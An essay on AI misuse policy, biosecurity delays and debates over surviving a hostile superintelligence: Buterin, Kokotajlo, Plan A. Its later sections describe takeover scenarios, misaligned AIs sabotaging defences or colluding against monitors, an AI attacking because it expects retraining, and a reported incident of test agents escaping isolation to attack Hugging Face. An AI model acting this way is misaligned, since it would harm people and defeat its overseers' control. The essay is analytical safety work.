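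They also argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or a fraud, depending on who sends it, to whom and with what link. Email filters and banks have that context, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. This argument is convincing for fraud but weaker for help with weapons, where the request can be hard to explain innocently.

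Slow adoption of AI is also less reassuring for security than for employment. An attacker who works alone can use a new model on the day it is released, whereas a hospital first has to find money, train staff and test the system. If organisations take years to adopt new technology, the delay mostly affects defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that individuals adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

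Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that restrictions provide extra time but thinks governments should plan for them to fail. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she calls the time between an AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". At first only a few expensive models have the ability, and then the cost falls until almost anyone can get it. Tests on the most advanced models therefore give everyone else early warning of a particular danger, and she recommends using the buffer to prepare for it.

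In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues trace the chain of events from someone's use of a model to the first harm and its wider effects, and look for ways society can prepare to break it at each stage. In an attack on an electricity grid, for example, laws and account checks can discourage the attempt, patched control systems can stop the break-in, and spare equipment can shorten the blackout, all without controlling who has the model. If each of these three defences halved the remaining harm, one eighth of the original harm would be left.

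Measuring such preparation is difficult. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how exposed a country is to an AI-related shock, how well it could cope and how far it is adapting. These include how quickly organisations install software patches and how many medical supplies the country stores. In a trial on Australia, they found that the country could improve its emergency stockpiles, its government cybersecurity and its screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

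The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, finds that efforts to build resilience are uneven and that most have not yet faced a real test. Controls on models are hardly better tested, so this does not make resilience the worse option, but it is a reason to doubt that resilience is already a complete plan.

Open models can also help the defence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should preserve a mixture of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. A small hospital, for example, might run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should reduce risks to acceptable levels before release. This requirement would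 catch careless developers, but developers cannot guarantee safeguards that users can remove.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

A resilient society survives failures and learns from them, but a pathogen that killed most people would leave no chance to do either. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

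Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a danger too great for society to absorb does not make models any easier to contain. But even if restrictions eventually fail, as they argue, some could still last long enough to matter. Together, the objection and the reply suggest treating different dangers differently. Delay helps little against fraud, which society already absorbs every day, but it helps a great deal against a contagious pathogen if people use the time to prepare.

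### One model, eight months

Suppose that in January a company discovers that its new model can guide a novice through much of the work that used to require a trained biologist. The company keeps the weights private and blocks dangerous requests, but in September another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and users soon remove its safeguards. Such a model is plausible, since Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts.

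Suppose also that 1,000 people a year want to use such help for a mass attack, that the first company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and that one in 100 of those who get the help succeeds. (All these figures are invented.) While the first company has the only such model, we should expect 0.1 successful attacks a year, or about a 6 per cent chance of one during the eight months. After September we should expect ten a year, and a successful attack in the first month is more likely than not.

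Prevention alone would have to stop every capable developer from publishing such a model until a good defence existed. If ten companies in several countries could match it, and each had a 10 per cent chance of publishing in a given year, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did so that year. Limits on chips could delay publication. If the computing needed to match the model falls by two-thirds each year, cutting a follower's supply to a third delays its publication by about a year, from month 8 to month 20. Distillation or stolen weights would shorten the delay.

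Preparation alone would have to make attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed by September, just to make up for the safeguards that users had removed. Making attacks less deadly would help too. Few of the available measures would be ready:

| Measure | Time needed | Ready in eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators for essential workers | Months, if factories have spare capacity | Partly |
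| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | 11 months from the new American policy to full effect, and only for federally funded buyers | No |
| A vaccine against a new virus | 100 days at best, and 11 months for Covid-19 | Only after an attack begins |
| Clean air in most buildings | Many years | No |

Even at its best, DNA screening would fall far short of the hundredfold reduction. But if publication were delayed to month 20, governments could by then have screening in force, respirators stockpiled and filters installed in the most crowded buildings. If they did nothing in the extra year, the attacks would begin a year later.

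The same calculation looks more favourable for software, where a repair can reach most users within weeks. But most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed when AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn. So defenders used only part of the time they had, even in the field that is easiest to defend.

Someone also has to tell the defenders that the eight months have begun. The American order lets officials see new models early, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the classified test measures hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be covered. The people who make respirators and screen DNA orders have no part in the process.

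## A hostile superintelligence: many defenders or one guardian

A language model can help a novice make a pathogen, but the novice still has to carry out the work, whereas a superintelligence might pursue goals of its own. It could also run as a great many copies, each better than any human at research, hacking and persuasion. Researchers call an AI aligned if it has the goals its makers intended, and misaligned otherwise. Nobody yet has a reliable way to check the goals of an AI that is smarter than the people checking. People who take the danger seriously disagree about how humanity might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Some put their hope in many well-armed defenders, including other AIs, while others think survival depends on whether the most powerful AI is trustworthy.

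### A race that rewards haste

AI plays a small part in Bostrom's 2019 paper. It monitors people in the Panopticon, and he lists it among the technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to do enormous damage. He describes this danger most clearly in a footnote to a story about the atomic bomb.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that it would have taken ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler was building a bomb and would accept a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead.

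According to Bostrom, whoever leads a race to superintelligence could face a similar choice between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. Watching for fanatics would not help, because nobody in this scenario wants a catastrophe. This is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the powerful have bad incentives, and Bostrom's remedy for those is global governance.

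In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to build the first transformative AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. So can information, because teams that know how close their rivals are have more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for proposals that rely on openness, unless something also stops the teams from racing.

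Bostrom's general term for a world that has escaped such races is a singleton. He defined it in 2006 as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify. The term applies whether the arrangement is good or bad. A superintelligence could give its owner this kind of supremacy, or take it for itself.

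Bostrom's recent writing does not simply recommend a singleton. In 2025 he proposed that companies should develop advanced AI with shares open to investors from every country, so that many people would own part of the result. In 2026 he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something and superintelligence might bring cures. If only people now living count, he argues, a long delay would lose many lives, so he favours moving quickly until the technology is close and then pausing briefly before the last step. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from a mistake than from a delay.

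### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In one of its two endings, the United States races China, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and covers the prairies with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

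In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin asked whether a hostile superintelligence could win as easily as AI 2027 describes, leaving aside whether one would come so soon or be hostile. He thought the scenario gave one AI enormous powers while everyone else made no progress. Medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario, and he argued that a world that could do that would also have much better defences.

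Buterin estimates that in a biological attack, cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediately telling people they are infected could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread 18-fold, just enough to stop measles, which spreads more easily than almost any other disease. But this estimate assumes that the measures reach everyone. If each covered only four fifths of transmission, the reduction would be about sevenfold, which would stop the original Covid virus but not measles. Routine sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a biological weapon to spread worldwide unnoticed.

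Filters usually take decades to install, but Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and sensors in buildings. He admits that his biological argument does not cover mirror life or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, though he thinks people could see how to defend against those. This looks too hopeful for mirror bacteria, since nobody knows how to protect forests and oceans from them.

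He does not expect humans to win outright either. He thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Deterrence is useless against the apocalyptic residual, but an AI with plans for the future has something to lose. Suppose it would lose everything if an attack failed, and keeping the peace would leave it with half of what victory would bring. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. But if it expects its makers to retrain or replace it next month, peace is worth almost nothing to it, and even a slim chance of winning may be enough reason to attack. Filters and sensors can lower its chance of winning, but how much it values peace depends on how people treat it.

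Buterin is even more confident about software. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, he expects better tools for finding flaws to help attackers at first but defenders in the end. He expects bugs to remain in unimportant programs and where people cannot say exactly what they want, but not in the code that controls life support or power. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than humans could not write such code without bugs, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story assumes. This argument assumes that some of the copies are working for the defenders.

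He proposes countering persuasion with a less uniform media landscape and a personal AI that is loyal to its owner. He mentions a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone for scams and rumours. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly weaker AI analyst to help them. Not everyone would need a personal AI at first, because a few politicians, officials and programmers make the decisions that matter most in a short crisis.

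Buterin says these collective defences would succeed only if the hostile AI did not control all the local bodies that provide physical security, could not hack every country's defences at once, and did not dominate public discussion so completely that nobody tried to resist. The first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments choose locally developed tools or all rely on one contractor. His general advice is to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. A world without a single ruler cannot run universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could take over a centralized defence and turn it against the people it protects.

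### Police or armour

Kokotajlo (2025) annotated the essay a day later in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed with more of it than one might expect, including the worry about relying on a single dominant AI, but disagreed most clearly about armouring the sheep. Armour is better where it is available, he wrote, but societies deal with murder by catching murderers because dressing everyone in body armour is not feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

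Many successful systems combine defence with policing. Since 2001 airlines have fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and airports still search passengers. But policing works against murder because the police are much stronger than any murderer. To hunt down a hostile superintelligence, people would need one at least as strong on their own side. Kokotajlo would therefore concentrate on keeping the strongest AIs of the day aligned. Weaker AIs might be misaligned without disaster.

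He also thought Buterin had set the bar too low. Good preparation might well prevent a sudden, total victory, and Kokotajlo suspects real events would be messier than his story. But to stop the AI from winning in the end, France would have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies, not just make its power grid unhackable.

Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, pointed out that Buterin's answer to this was to avoid having one AI in command of everything. Governments could buy military AI from several companies and give different units different systems. Finnveden thinks this is plausible and worth encouraging, but he doubts it would be enough if all the systems were misaligned.

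### The same AIs would build the defences

The most damaging reply to Buterin came from Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He observed that nearly all the defensive technology in this future would come from AI, and that the best AIs in the story are allied. They could fail to invent a device that threatened their plans, or build a poor version of it.

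Kokotajlo agreed. He imagined that the leading company would buy, partner with or crush its rivals during 2028, leaving no independent AI to build wearable vaccine printers or loyal analysts, and that people would not yet know how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might transform the economy, thought that sabotage would be harder to hide. The company's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts think of an excellent idea that the AI left out, the staff have evidence that it is holding back and can train it to stop.

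Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people fear that AI companies will gather too much power, and outside experts could list reforms that OpenAI ought to adopt. OpenAI would be doing few of them, yet nobody would treat this as proof of bad intentions, because organisations often neglect good ideas. An AI could likewise fund many showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Finnveden replied that a company has far more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the outcome would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

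This concession makes the dispute partly about people's attitudes. Davidson's test needs few resources, and a company could start using it long before its AI became superintelligent. It would work best on sabotage that human experts can recognise and worst in fields where the AI already understands far more than they do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a simpler reason to doubt that defensive AI would stay ahead. He wrote that people who expect it to should be able to point to examples. By 2025 some chatbot users had developed delusions in long conversations with AI, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of their delusions. He added that even the Covid pandemic did not lead governments to shut down the research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in fast defences.

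People do sometimes begin to build defences in advance, but getting everyone to finish is harder. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug before it could do much damage, though they knew the exact date it would strike. In 2026 Anthropic gave software defenders a head start, which is close to what Yudkowsky says does not happen, but most of the open-source flaws the company reported were still unfixed in November.

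### Would hostile AIs side with each other?

Buterin's picture requires several powerful AIs that are not all on the same side. Demski doubts that having more companies would achieve this. Even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, and the output of one model already ends up in the training data of others.

Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. One commenter suggested that an AI might do better by siding with humans. If three AIs split the future equally, each gets a third, whereas humans might offer 80 per cent to the one that helped them defeat the other two. Another, Thane Ruthenis, objected that humans could not hold a superintelligence to such a bargain, because it could betray them as soon as it no longer needed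 them, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would be rigged.

Davidson gave two reasons why humans might be the more attractive partners. A single defector can expose the whole conspiracy. Humans can also use courts and laws to make promises they mean to keep, while the conspirators would be promising to share power in the middle of a coup. He compared the conspirators to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after winning. Humans might not have to offer much if an AI gained less and less from each additional resource.

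Finnveden granted much of this but doubted that people would make a credible offer. He also expected smarter AIs to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not need to trust one another. Humans might eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would probably become competent at making such deals, and that people might not.

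The only evidence so far comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined the attack. This counts against the hope that agents will naturally police one another. It is weaker evidence about rival agents, because these came from one company and had the same task. Models from competing companies might behave differently if they were trained to report each other, and researchers can test that now.

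### Is six months a long time?

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival AI could prepare defences against any particular attack. But if the friendly AI was six months behind during a period of explosive progress, he thinks it would probably lose, because the hostile AI would find a strategy the friendly one had not considered. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. Even then, at least one company would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

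Davidson disagreed, arguing that a takeover by force needs factories, robots and weapons, which even a superintelligence would need years to build on a large scale. A six-month lead in intelligence then matters much less, because the follower catches up before the leader can use it. He concluded that if the world can still turn out well when one laboratory solves alignment and the others fail, governments should not merge all the laboratories into one project, because that project might fail.

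His argument is convincing for attacks by robot armies but weaker for hacking, persuasion or a pathogen, which need little construction. Slow construction also delays the defenders, who must fit billions of rooms with filters, while an attacker has to prepare only one good attack.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave further reasons for pessimism in a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AI. He asked whether a safe and powerful AI, built first by careful people, could protect everyone from the dangerous ones that careless people would build later. The safe AI would be at a disadvantage because its owners would want it to obey the law, respect property and ask permission, whereas a rogue AI could steal money and computers and lie to anyone. The owners might also hesitate to give their AI much freedom, because they could not be sure it was safe.

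This handicap could be large. To install air filters, for example, a defender has to persuade the owner of every building, or a government that can compel them. Byrnes's argument is a reason to settle such permissions early, while there is time to argue about them. It also helps explain why some people conclude that the safe AI should take charge.

### One AI in charge, or ten

A single guardian might be able to stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival, but it might also be impossible to correct. Buterin thinks that helping one well-meaning hegemon to win could well make the world less safe, because no countermeasures would remain if the hegemon itself went wrong. He also expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the armed forces, which would make it harder to align.

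Much depends on how many hostile AIs it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose that each powerful AI has the same chance of being hostile, independently of the others:

| Chance that any one AI is hostile | Disaster if one AI is in charge | Disaster with ten AIs, if it takes at least six hostile ones | Disaster with ten AIs, if one hostile AI is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 65 per cent |
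| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 5 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

If defence is strong enough that a hostile minority loses, ten AIs are far safer than one, as long as each is more likely than not to be friendly. If a single hostile AI can destroy everyone, ten are far worse. Buterin's air filters and verified software are meant to move the world from the second situation to the first. Demski's point about shared training undermines the table's assumption that the AIs are independent. If the ten were effectively copies, relying on a majority of them would be no safer than relying on a single AI.

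The bottom row is worrying. In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). If he is right, neither one guardian nor ten is acceptable, and the first task is to make each AI less likely to turn on people.

An aligned guardian would not remove all the danger either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that an AI with good goals can still malfunction. They argue that once society has given an AI enough access and authority to cause a catastrophe, society has entered a "state of vulnerability" that people must manage indefinitely, with emergency plans, monitoring and strict limits on what the AI may do. A guardian able to stop every rival would need more access and authority than any other system.

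### Threats of sabotage

Someone also has to build the guardian, and rival states may not allow it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors described a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would have its project sabotaged by rivals. The rivals could start by secretly spoiling a training run and go as far as bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

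The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, but sabotage has to succeed before the project does. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, so it does not need to know exactly what its enemy is planning. Here, rivals must notice the project in time, agree on what counts as an aggressive bid, and find all the computers. If AI research speeds up sharply, they might have only weeks. A nervous government would have reason to strike early, on weak evidence, and the victim might not treat the loss of its most valuable industry as a limited blow.

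A state that expected attacks on its data centres would have reason to hide or bury them and to keep inspectors out, as Iran did after the bombing of its enrichment plants. Sabotage also does nothing about a danger that both sides share, since two cautious rivals could deter each other and still build misaligned systems at the same pace.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, wants the rivals to agree instead. Its scenario for this, Plan A, appeared on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that day that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

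Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
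4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use millions or billions of these AIs to work out how to align stronger ones.
6. Around 2040, once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.

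Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check, with no single global regulator. Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can see what values the AIs have and competitors can catch up. Such openness made the race more dangerous in Bostrom's model, but under Plan A the ceiling would stop anyone from using the information to race ahead. Kokotajlo expects a world of many similar AIs, with none dominant.

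During the pause, the plan relies mainly on containment. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and refer anything suspicious to people. This monitoring would fail if the AIs conspired in the way Finnveden fears. The designers therefore add other safeguards, including constant tests by humans and by AIs that pretend to be hostile, and a willingness to bargain with any AI that escapes.

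Step 6 is a limited version of the guardian. If somebody staged a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI would refuse. Bostrom would see this as a cure for the world's most dangerous incentives. The safeguard works only if step 5 has succeeded, and a mistake there would put the weapons in the wrong hands.

### Could the deal hold?

The inspections look feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, found that states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. With a serious effort, they could check compliance with rules about AI in data centres within a few years, though other AI activities would be harder to verify. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a jointly trusted data centre that can run checks without revealing either side's secrets. Rodriguez and Cox report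 the AI Futures Project's estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

The planners worry less about cheating than about the deal collapsing. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team put the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. The chance is low because such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The same comment put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent, which over ten years is a risk of about 7 per cent a year. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, while the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before breaking down over Ukraine. At 7 per cent a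 year, a 20-year pause would have about a one in four chance of surviving, so the planners do not want to wait longer than they must.

If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off, since both sides would resume the race with ten or a hundred times more computing power. Kokotajlo proposes that both sides destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Each side could wreck the other's computers but would lose its own, which brings back the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce a treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that the plan explains this stalemate and the inspections in detail but has almost no procedure for making decisions. Two governments that can see everything could still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to raise the ceiling.

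Some of the critics whom Mowshowitz discusses expect China to refuse any deal that locks in American superiority, and the United States to refuse any deal that gives it up. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Kokotajlo's group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one loaded chamber in six does give nearly the same odds. Suppose the risk without the plan is 50 per cent. The chance that governments adopt it then lowers the overall risk only to between 43 and 48 per cent. On his estimates, raising the odds of an agreement would therefore reduce the risk more than perfecting its details.

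Plan A also has drawbacks if superintelligence is a long way off. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that preparing for superintelligence conflicts with preparing for ordinary misuse. Restricting AI to a few actors might help to contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power and makes society less resilient to misuse. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. Another reader imagined the officials who now hunt illegal immigrants being ordered to hunt illegal data centres, and suspected they would make many mistakes.

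The plan reduces this conflict by giving everyone access to AI below the ceiling, and it sets aside a small part of the new wealth for defensive acceleration. That money would be most useful against an AI trained on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never found. Such an AI would be weaker than the ones in public use, which could help defend against it, and Buterin's armour would have a much better chance against it than against Consensus-1.
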